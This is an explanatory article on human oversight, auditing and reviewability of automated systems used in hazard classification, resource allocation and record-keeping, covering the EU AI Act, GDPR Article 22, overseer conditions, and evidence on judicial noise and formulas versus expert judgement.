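# Human oversight and auditing of AI systems that classify hazards, allocate resources and keep records

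## What these systems decide, and why a decision can be impossible to check

Public bodies and companies use automated systems to rate dangers, to decide who gets care, money or emergency help, and to write the records of those decisions. People check these systems mainly through human oversight, in which somebody watches the system at work and can correct it, and auditing, in which somebody from outside examines it against a standard. The systems range from scoring formulas that a clerk could work through on paper to software built on large AI models. A system's complexity is only a partial guide to how hard it is to check. A short formula that nobody outside the supplier is allowed to see can be harder to check than a neural network whose every result somebody later compares with the facts.

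*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a policy paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, puts the UK public sector's AI purchases at over 1,500 contracts with a reported value of £3.35 billion. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also writes that the systems "are not subject to meaningful scrutiny". That is a campaigner's judgement, and it needs more evidence than the number of contracts, which measures how much the state buys but not how closely anyone checks it.

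### Three tasks that depend on one another

Hazard classification means sorting a substance, place, person or event into a class of danger that triggers rules or action. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) gives the example of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a machine-learning system combines administrative data into risk scores that support child-welfare screening.

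Resource allocation means deciding who receives a limited good, how much of it and in what order. *Essential Services*, a European Commission page of examples for the EU's AI Act, describes a typical case in which a local authority has fewer home-care hours than its residents need, and a system sets priorities among the people who qualify.

Record-keeping is the least noticeable of the tasks. The Commission's page describes a tool that transcribes a conversation between a benefits case handler and an applicant, then writes a summary for use in deciding eligibility.

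An emergency call shows how these tasks depend on each other. One program transcribes the caller's words, and another uses the transcript to assign an urgency class, which determines who gets the next free ambulance. If the first program transcribes "he's not breathing" as "he's breathing", the urgency class will be too low and the ambulance will arrive late. If the patient's family later complains, an investigator will work from the same transcript and the decision log, the stored record of inputs, system version, output and human action for one decision. The investigator will conclude that the system correctly classed the call as low-urgency.

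Several kinds of software do this work. Fixed rules apply conditions and weights that people wrote in advance, so the same input always gives the same result. A predictive model estimates a quantity, such as the chance that a child will come to harm, from patterns in past cases. A language model produces text, such as a summary or a recommendation, from patterns in a very large body of writing. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, using other programs and choosing the steps without a person approving each one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes much the same distinctions. Its list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems separates expert systems, machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents.

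A person often takes part in the decision. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count a decision as automated if software makes it or supplies information that a person wholly or partly bases it on. That person normally works for the deployer, the body that uses the system to make decisions, and may never have spoken to the developer who built it.

### Accountability, oversight, audit and reviewability

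Debates about checking these systems use four terms that are easy to confuse. One of them, accountability, is about who has to justify a decision, and to whom. Cobbe and colleagues follow the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, who describes it as an actor giving an account to a forum that can discuss the account and impose consequences. An ambulance service might answer to a court for one death, to a regulator for its response times and to elected politicians for its decision to buy the system, and each would ask for different documents.

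Human oversight means that people monitor a system while it is in use and have the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence justifies intervening. The overseer then needs the opportunity and the means to stop the system, modify its output or override it. An override replaces the system's result with a person's own decision. Correcting a wrong date of birth and running the system again is not an override, because the system still makes the decision.

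In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer meets four conditions:

- causal power: some available action would avert the risk
- epistemic access: the overseer knows that the risk is imminent and which action would avert it
- self-control: the overseer can actually carry the action out
- fitting intentions: the overseer wants to avert the risk

A dispatcher who has an override button but cannot hear the call can change the system's decision (causal power) but lacks the information to judge it (epistemic access). Even a dispatcher who hears the call may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

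In an independent audit, an auditor who neither built nor runs the system establishes whether it meets stated criteria. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, sets three conditions: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an evaluation of the whole system's risks. Most of the audits in the review lacked an external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role.

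Auditors also differ in how independent they are. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks four arrangements from least to most independent: self-review, review by a second team in the same reporting line, review by a separate organisation that the audited body pays, and review by an auditor whom another party appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms today are of the third kind. It also matters who chooses the measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that build the most advanced AI models, recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of validating those the company has chosen.

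Reviewability means that an outsider can later reconstruct how a decision was made in a particular case and assess it, including whether it was lawful. Cobbe and colleagues took the idea from English administrative law, in which courts treat a decision as a process that begins before the decision itself and continues through its effects. The records therefore have to cover why the deployer commissioned the system, how the developer trained and tested it, and what staff did with the output. An explanation of the model alone would miss many problems, because they often start with the purpose the system was used for or a bad assumption about its use. More records do not always help, since a regulator who receives everything in an unreadable form learns little, whether or not the sender intended that.

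### Ten thousand hazard reports

In a hypothetical case, an agency receives 10,000 hazard reports, of which 100 describe a real danger. Its system catches 90% of the real dangers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 reports.

| | Truly dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 hazards caught | 495 false alarms | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 missed hazards | 9,405 correctly left alone | 9,415 |
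| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A missed hazard is a real danger that the system classed as safe; a false alarm is a safe case that it classed as dangerous. The system is right about 95% of all reports, yet only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, point to a real danger. (A program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time and would catch nothing, which is why overall accuracy is a poor measure here.)

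False alarms are also easier to find than missed hazards. Staff will find most of the false alarms when they follow up the flags. The 10 missed hazards are among 9,415 reports that nobody has a particular reason to open, or about one in every 940.

### Six reasons why nobody may be able to check

The simplest obstacle is a rule that forbids anyone to overrule the result. Australia's home-care assessors worked under such a rule. They could see the algorithm's result for the person they were assessing but could not replace it. However much they knew, they lacked what *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* calls causal power. Whoever made such a rule can repeal it, because the obstacle is not technical.

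A decision can also be impossible to check because someone has chosen to keep the method secret, which Cobbe and colleagues call intentional opacity. They cite an applicant in Australia who asked how an automated system calculated rental subsidies and was not told, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected intellectual property. Intentional opacity can hide simple arithmetic as thoroughly as it hides a neural network. The deployer may not know the method either, if it bought the result without the right to see how it was produced.

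The volume of decisions also makes checking difficult. In the example, an agency with a modest staff could open all 585 flagged reports, but hardly the other 9,415. A small sample would not help much, because 100 unflagged reports drawn at random would include a missed hazard only about one time in ten. Some systems leave no time for a check before they act. Santoro points to Los Angeles and New York, where AI-enabled systems adjust traffic signals dynamically, without a person approving each change.

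Complexity comes only fourth among the reasons a decision can be impossible to check, though it gets most of the attention. Even with full access and plenty of time, an expert may be unable to match a learned model's mathematics to the reasons a person would give for a decision. Santoro thinks the difficulty grows when one system balances many goals. He imagines a city platform that runs traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budgets together. The platform sends police patrols where recorded incidents are high, the extra patrols record more incidents, and its predictions appear to come true. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain how the system made its trade-offs. This hypothetical example shows that such a failure is conceivable, but not how common it is. One proposed remedy, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge work that they could not judge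 unaided.

A checker may have the power to overrule, the method, the time and the understanding, and still lack ground truth, the independently established fact that would make a decision right or wrong. In the example, 100 reports are dangerous by assumption. A real agency sees only 585 flags and 9,415 unflagged reports. It has to find out which reports are dangerous, and sometimes it cannot. If inspectors act on a flag and no accident follows, the agency may be unable to tell whether the flag was a false alarm or the inspectors prevented the accident.

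There may be no fact to check an allocation decision against. Whether one frail person should get ten hours of help a week so that another can have fourteen depends on what people think is fair. Santoro distinguishes between administrative and political errors. Bad calibration or badly chosen data is an administrative error, which testing can expose. Failing to decide openly how much equity should count against efficiency is a political error, and a system can have one even if it passes every accuracy test.

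Last, the record may be untrustworthy, as with the misheard emergency call, often without anyone having falsified it. Cobbe and colleagues describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people who design, buy and run a system do not think to record the parts of the process that a later inquiry will need. They add that an incomplete record may mislead that inquiry about where the fault lies. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* holds that even access to a system's internals is insufficient for a rigorous audit if the material is unattested, meaning that nobody has vouched that what the auditor received is what the system really ran on.

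### What the EU's AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches special duties to systems that it classes as high-risk. They include a duty to design the system so that people can oversee and override it, which Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, summarises, and a duty to make it log its own operation. One list of high-risk uses stands in the Act's third annex, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces it. Three entries matter most here:

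- systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances or set priorities among them, or triage emergency patients
- systems with which public authorities, or others on their behalf, evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them
- safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity

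The Act's reason for the first entry, given in a passage on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that these systems make decisions in situations that are very critical for people's life, health and property.

The list is organised by use, regardless of how hard a decision is to check, so some of its boundaries are odd. It does not include systems that sort chemicals into danger classes. According to the European Commission, a wildfire system that triggers or recommends the dispatch of crews is high-risk, but one that only models how a fire might spread is not. The Commission's companion page *Critical Infrastructure*, which refers to guidelines still in draft, classes a system that detects anomalies in electricity-grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns. The page does not class as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in similar data for a human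 operator to check, though an operator may find it hard to tell the two apart.

The requirements for listed systems mostly do not apply to record-keeping tools. On the Commission's reading, a tool that transcribes emergency calls falls outside the list because it does not evaluate or classify them. A tool that summarises benefits interviews is on the list but is exempt if the case handler was present, can check the summary and does not treat it as decisive. This is reasonable for each tool on its own, but it means that the software that produces the evidence for every later check is the least regulated, and that the exemption depends on the case handler's diligence.

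None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were running late, and in July 2026 the European Union postponed them. The duties for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A city that starts using a home-care system in November 2027 and does not change its design can therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply.

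## The case for a person who can overrule each decision

The most familiar way to check an automated system is to let a person overrule it in any individual case. Three arguments for this concern accuracy, responsibility, and what the state owes the people whose cases it decides. Someone who rejects the argument about accuracy can still accept the other two.

### Missing facts, responsibility and the right to a hearing

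Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits in the United States, argue that human oversight brings in context that a system either lacks or cannot interpret. A form records only what its designers expected to matter. Suppose that a woman of 86 applies for home care, and the form correctly records that her daughter lives with her. On a home visit, the assessor learns that the daughter will move abroad next month. The form has no field for that, so the system gives the woman the hours of care meant for someone with family help.

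It would be cheaper to let the system decide routine cases and pass unusual ones to staff. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, favours such hand-overs. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an operator when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. The software can detect that conflict because both figures are in its data, but the daughter's move is not, so it has nothing to flag. If a person is needed to learn facts missing from the data, then either staff must be in contact with every applicant, or every applicant must be able to reach a member of staff.

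Knowing more does not guarantee a better decision. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also write that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, but their source is Ben Green's article *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which criticises such policies. Only experiments can show whether reviewers notice a system's errors.

One argument for having a person decide is that somebody must answer for the result. Unlike a formula, an official can explain the decision in court and be dismissed for it. If the official is named, the applicant knows whom to ask, and a judge knows whose reasons to examine. But the official may be blamed for a decision that somebody else effectively made. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns of arrangements that give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. So the argument supports naming an official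 only if that person has real power over the result. Otherwise, naming the official draws attention away from whoever chose the system and set its rules.

The argument for a hearing does not depend on accuracy in the same way. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials in New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The Court found written submissions inadequate, partly because they did not let recipients adapt their arguments to the points the decision-maker seemed to find important. Such a hearing requires a decision-maker who can listen and change their mind.

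A right to a hearing does not always guarantee a full hearing before a decision takes effect. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government. Under a right to a hearing, a person also reviews only the decisions that somebody contests. This is far less work than reviewing every decision, but it leaves out people who do not know that something went wrong, or who cannot complain in time, such as a man having a heart attack who is placed too low in an ambulance queue.

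### Four powers that are easy to confuse

When a supplier says that staff "can change the outcome", it may mean any of four powers.

| Power | What the person can change | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting inputs | A fact that the system works from | The method, and the system's authority to decide |
| Overriding a result | The decision in one case | The result that the next similar applicant will get |
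| Hearing an appeal | A decision already made, after listening to the person affected | Any harm done while that person waited |
| Stopping the system | All further results | Decisions already made |

Suppose the form gives the applicant's age as 68 instead of 86. The assessor can correct the figure and run the system again, and the applicant may get more hours. Every entry about the daughter is true, so the assessor can account for her move only by overriding the decision. Without an override, the applicant has to appeal and may go without enough care for weeks. If a dozen other files also have ages with reversed digits, somebody should stop the system until the fault is fixed. That will probably be a manager, since few organisations would let one assessor suspend a service for a whole city.

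A public body that lets its staff correct inputs but not overrule results can therefore still say accurately that they influence those results.

Formal authority may not be enough either. One flawed assumption about oversight, according to the EDPS, is that operators really have the authority to decide. Operators may leave a result alone because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right, or because the data are so specialised that they feel unqualified to object. The EDPS's example is the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. This is good evidence that advisers without power cannot correct a system, but weaker evidence about operators who hesitate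 to use the power they have, a problem that is probably harder to fix.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A benefits agency will more often rely on a law, in which case the safeguards depend on the "suitable measures" that law lays down.

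Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having a clerk click on each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union restricted a related workaround in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. On one reading of Article 22, the bank had made the decision and SCHUFA had only supplied a number. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it in practice, even though the lender formally decided whether to grant the loan.

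The EDPS similarly recommends that deployers presume a system is deciding when its operators rely heavily on its recommendations. It cites a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement doesn't by itself show deference, because careful officers would also agree most of the time with a tool that was usually right. To tell deference from judgement, one would need to know what the officers did when the tool was wrong.

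The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can override them. According to Bauer's summary of Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this work to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. Article 14 does not give the affected person a hearing. The July 2026 amendments delayed these duties but, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

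Bauer thinks a regulator will find these duties hard to verify. An inspector can see that the deployer appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer would recognise a bad result and reject it. Bauer runs a compliance company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the difficulty is real, since a training certificate doesn't show whether the training worked.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a developer cannot avoid the high-risk duties by putting a person between the system and the decision. The class depends on the system's intended purpose, so even a person with full power to overturn every result would make no difference. The Commission reasons that the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so such oversight cannot also be a reason to stop treating them as high-risk.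 In Bauer's less strict account of the draft, a system stays high-risk if the person the developer adds has no real power to reject its results.

The draft's clearest examples are two tools for emergency calls. One listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency. The other picks out urgent calls in a queue and alerts the call-taker, who decides what to do. Both are high-risk even though a person makes the decision.

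Human involvement can still count indirectly, as evidence that a system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work. The draft classifies the wildfire system that recommends dispatching crews as high-risk even though staff decide. Yet it exempts a system that interprets weather risks to help position firefighters in advance, partly because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities. That is close to the reasoning the draft rejects elsewhere. The European Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans separate ones on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, which would have to address what counts as adequate oversight.

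In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets requirements for federal agencies' use of AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the operators, provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe. They must also offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". That qualification gives agencies considerable discretion, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular use.

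Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement. At the two upper levels a person must make the final decision, whereas the AI Act mostly requires that somebody be able to step in. The directive also requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision.

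### Approving every decision or supervising the stream

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approval from supervision by asking what happens if the person does nothing. Under an approval requirement, no decision comes out until the person acts, so they compare the person to a gate. Under supervision, decisions come out by default and the person can prevent or change them, so they compare the person to a switch. An older ten-level scale of automation puts the two only one level apart, as if this were a step like any other. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead.

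An office that sends out home-care decisions could require an assessor to sign each letter first, or it could send the letters at five o'clock unless the assessor holds one back. If the assessor is ill for a week, applicants have to wait when a signature is required. Under the other rule, every letter goes out unchecked and nobody outside the office notices a difference. An approval requirement can also fail without causing a delay, because it protects nobody if the assessor signs every letter without checking it. It is still an approval requirement in Baum and Laux's sense, since the letters could not go out without the signature.

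Baum and Laux think that Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, requires approval and that Article 14 of the AI Act requires supervision. They argue that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than somebody who approves everything by habit. This is plausible, but their argument is conceptual and they do not measure either arrangement. Article 14 also does not fit their reading entirely, because it requires approval in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two people must, with some exceptions, separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

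Only some forms of supervision allow a person to overrule each decision. A supervisor may watch decisions as they happen, review the logs every month, or set limits in advance on what the system may do. A monthly review can improve later decisions, but it doesn't help an applicant who has already received a wrong letter. Baum and Laux therefore focus on whether the supervisor can intervene before a decision takes effect, and attach little importance to how much time passes. For example, an assessor who reviews a week's letters on Friday, before any are sent, can still change every one.

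The main objection to having a person approve every decision is the labour. At three minutes each, the 10,000 hazard reports in the earlier example would take one person 500 hours, and agencies often buy these systems to save that time. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accept that proper oversight needs staff, time and money, and that existing research does not settle which form suits public benefits.

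Hurried approval is also unpleasant work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer where they thought the AI was weak. The workshops were small and the participants were reporting their own experience, so the result does not show that selective checking catches more errors. It does suggest that requiring people to approve everything may reduce their motivation to check carefully.

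### One dispatcher on a night shift

A dispatcher in an ambulance control room might work with software that transcribes each call, proposes an urgency class and, after 20 seconds, assigns an ambulance on that basis unless the dispatcher changes the class. If a man rings to say that his father "isn't right", the software might propose a low class even though the dispatcher can hear slow, gasping breaths in the background, which can be a sign of cardiac arrest.

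*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz and colleagues, sets out conditions for effective oversight, and whether the father gets an ambulance in time depends on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, breaks the first two conditions into more practical questions.

To have causal power, the ability to avert the harm, the dispatcher needs an override button, permission to raise the class, enough of the 20 seconds to do it, and an ambulance to send. *Keeping an Eye on AI* adds that the overseer must be able to intervene as often as needed. If each override requires a written justification that takes two minutes, the dispatcher can manage that once in a shift but not 40 times.

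Epistemic access, the knowledge to see the danger and the remedy, can fail at several points. The dispatcher must be able to hear the call, because the transcript may leave out the breathing. The dispatcher must then notice the breathing, perhaps with three other calls open, and interpret it correctly. Better software might help the dispatcher hear and notice it, but interpreting it depends mostly on medical training, which an ambulance service may be tempted to cut once it has a system that classifies calls.

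Faas and colleagues give tiredness and drunkenness as examples of what would undermine self-control, and tiredness is an obvious risk eleven hours into a night shift. Incentives may undermine fitting intentions, even though few dispatchers are indifferent to whether a caller's father dies. If managers count overrides as errors, or reward staff for clearing calls quickly, accepting the proposed class may be the safest choice for a dispatcher's career.

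Oversight is effective only if all four conditions hold, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. If each held in nine calls out of ten, and the failures were independent, all four would hold in about two-thirds of calls (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). But failures probably cluster, since a tired dispatcher is also more likely to miss a sound, and this would raise the figure somewhat, though never above 90%.

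*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three increasingly demanding aims for human oversight. The service could expect the dispatcher only to take over when the software fails, to catch its errors as well, or to work with it so well that the two do better than either alone. The last aim requires restraint as well as vigilance, because if the dispatcher raises the class of every doubtful call, ambulances will go to people with sprained ankles while someone with a stroke waits.

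It is also awkward for dispatchers to act as a check on a system they use to do their own job. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked for a long time with software that warns of deteriorating patients. The clinician can override the software, but using it has partly shaped how they recognise danger. Using a dispatch system could similarly change how dispatchers interpret what they hear. Baum and Laux recommend adding people at other levels of the organisation who do not depend on the system for their daily work.

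*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes two such levels above the dispatcher. At one, analysts study results over weeks or months and have the developer retrain or redesign the system. At the other, compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. These people can find things that no dispatcher could. If the software under-rates callers with a particular accent, each dispatcher may meet only a few of them in a month and blame each mistake on a bad line. An analyst who compares the proposed classes with what ambulance crews found on arrival can see the pattern, but too late to help the callers whose cases revealed it.

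The framework includes a template for recording who watches what, who may intervene and how. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk that two officially appointed overseers would each leave a decision to the other. An ambulance service could find the same risk between a dispatcher and a shift supervisor before it caused a death. The researchers did not test whether organisations that fill in the template make fewer harmful decisions afterwards.

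## The case for consistent automated decisions, judged by their results

Opponents of case-by-case overrides think that people should write the rules and test the results, but leave single decisions alone. Their argument has four steps:

1. People who judge the same case disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgement.
2. A fixed procedure gives like cases the same result.
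3. Each time somebody changes a single result at their own discretion, some of the inconsistency comes back.
4. By comparing many results with the facts, people can find the errors in a fixed procedure, and one change then corrects them for everybody.

The Australian government cited consistency to defend its rule that home-care assessors could not overrule an algorithm. There is strong evidence that people disagree when judging the same case. But people can find and correct a fixed procedure's errors only under certain conditions, which many public decisions do not meet.

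### How far judges disagree

In a 1974 study, U.S. federal judges read the same files, based largely on 20 real cases, and said what sentences they would impose. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the harshest and mildest sentences in one case were more than 17 years apart. This was the most extreme gap, so it is weak evidence of how much judges ordinarily disagree.

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) gives a better idea of the typical case. Interviewers showed federal judges across the country the same 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud, each with seven facts such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. Across the 208 judges in the analysis, the average prison term was 84 months. The facts of the case explained 45% of the variance in prison terms (a measure of how widely they spread), and the judge's general harshness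 explained 21%. Another 23% came from judges reacting differently to particular facts, such as being harsh on robbery but lenient on fraud. Differences between judges therefore explained about as much of the variance as the facts of the case did. Judges know more than seven facts in real cases, and Clancy and colleagues treat their figures as indicators of disagreement rather than precise measures.

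Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) named this kind of unwanted variation "noise" in their book *Noise*. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein report that two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years when the average sentence was seven years, apparently using the same survey. They call differences in general harshness "level noise" and differences in how judges react to particular cases "pattern noise". "Occasion noise", which Clancy and colleagues did not measure, is one person's inconsistency from day to day. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Kahneman says that judges' sentences can vary with the outside temperature, but he gives no figures.

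An organisation can measure its own noise by giving several employees the same file and comparing their answers. When an investment firm did this, any two analysts' valuations of the same company differed by 44% on average. The 828 executives surveyed on the question most often guessed that similar experts would differ by only 10%, according to a passage from the book quoted by Econlib.

Disagreement between judges is not always error, because judges with different goals can reason well and still choose different sentences. One may want to deter other robbers, while another wants to reform the robber being sentenced. Clancy and colleagues also asked the judges what they wanted each sentence to achieve, and a majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. A formula would end this disagreement by applying the same goal to every case. That may be an improvement, but somebody has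 to choose the goal, and no accuracy test can show that they chose well.

### Formulas against expert judgement

Consistency is of little use if a formula is consistently wrong. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and a statistical method had predicted the same outcomes. By a later count, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every study. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes some of the early studies.

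In a 1928 study, the sociologist Burgess predicted how 3,000 prisoners would do on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than his count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted new students' college grades after interviewing the students and reading their test results and an eight-page questionnaire. An equation that used only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

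Grove later led a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in eight. A difference counted as clear if it was at least roughly as large as the gap between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full account by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula had, and more. The experts' experience made little or no difference to the results.

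In nearly half of the studies, the expert and the formula tied, which Grove and Meehl think should count in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The studies are decades older than today's AI systems. They show that a tested formula usually matches or beats an expert, but that is no reason to trust a new model that nobody has tested. They also compare experts with formulas, whereas an agency has to choose between using a formula alone and letting an expert override its results.

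Formulas have an advantage partly because people weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next. People can still be good at observing those facts. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, psychiatrists rated patients on 30 points, some highly impressionistic, and a scale added up the ratings with fixed weights. Among patients who went into remission, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for 90%, and the psychiatric staff did so for 52%. A home-care system could similarly use an assessor's rating of how well somebody copes on the stairs, and leave only the weighing to the formula.

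### When a consistent error is better than an inconsistent one

Sibony and Sunstein point out that bias, the average error in one direction, and noise contribute to total error in the same way. The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance of the judgements, which measures the noise.

Suppose an applicant ought to get ten hours of home care a week, and three assessors award 6, 10 and 14 hours. Their average is right, so they have no bias, but their mean squared error is (16 + 0 + 16) ÷ 3, or about 10.7. A formula that always awards eight hours is two hours too low every time, but its mean squared error is only 4. A formula that always awards six hours is just as consistent, but its mean squared error is 16, which is worse than the assessors'.

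The agency can measure the assessors' noise by giving them the same file, even if it doesn't know that ten hours is the right answer. It does need to know the right answer to measure the formula's bias. Replacing the assessors with a formula therefore removes a measurable error, but may introduce a bias that the agency has no way to measure without that answer.

Software can be inconsistent too. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may assess the same file in two different ways. An agency that buys a language model for consistency should test it as it would test its staff, by giving it the same file several times.

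### What happened when American judges regained their discretion

US federal sentencing offers a rare test of whether inconsistency returns when judges regain discretion. From the late 1980s, guidelines gave judges a range of sentences for each case, based mostly on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. The guidelines were binding until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Rulings in 2007 gave judges more freedom to depart from them.

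Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, matched more than 600,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them between 2000 and 2009. She used courthouses that assign cases at random, so differences between judges' average sentences should come from the judges rather than their cases. Under the binding guidelines, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (harsher than about five in six judges) gave sentences 2.6 months longer than the average judge. After the 2007 rulings, the gap was 5.3 months.

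This is good evidence that discretion increases variation. The true increase may be larger, because Yang's figures compare judges' averages, and a judge who sentences robbers harshly and fraudsters leniently can look average.

Even under binding rules, prosecutors could still choose charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence, and Yang found that this was another prominent source of disparity. Similarly, an assessor in an automated benefits system who cannot change a client's hours could still describe her as less mobile than she is. This would be harder to detect than an open override because the false entry would look like a fact.

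More uniform sentences are not necessarily fairer. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* reports that critics attacked the federal guidelines almost immediately for stopping judges from considering relevant facts. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal district judges thought the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the old binding one. Judges have a stake in their own powers, but they had also handled the cases that the rules fitted badly.

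### Limits set in advance

In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, an article for the magazine *Crisis Response*, Santoro argues against more human control when the stakes are higher, though most people want it. In an emergency, he thinks, a person who steps in at the last moment is often too slow and inconsistent, and may have the same biases and gaps in knowledge that the system was meant to overcome.

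Santoro imagines a police dispatch system that sends too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods. Dispatchers could override its recommendations one at a time, but the cause would remain in the training data, the proxies for risk, or the weight the designers gave to efficiency over fairness. An override also affects other places, since a patrol car sent to one street is not available for another. Santoro wants officials to settle these trade-offs openly before the system starts work, test it under realistic conditions and then monitor its results. If it fails, he would ask why the designers did not anticipate the failure.

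Santoro also considers a system that looks for terrorist threats in traffic. White vans are too common for one to be suspicious by itself, but an experienced officer might notice that one is driving oddly, in an unusual place, at an unusual hour. Santoro disputes the usual conclusion that the officer must therefore keep the final say. He argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide the officer, developers should build them into the model, which can then apply them to every van.

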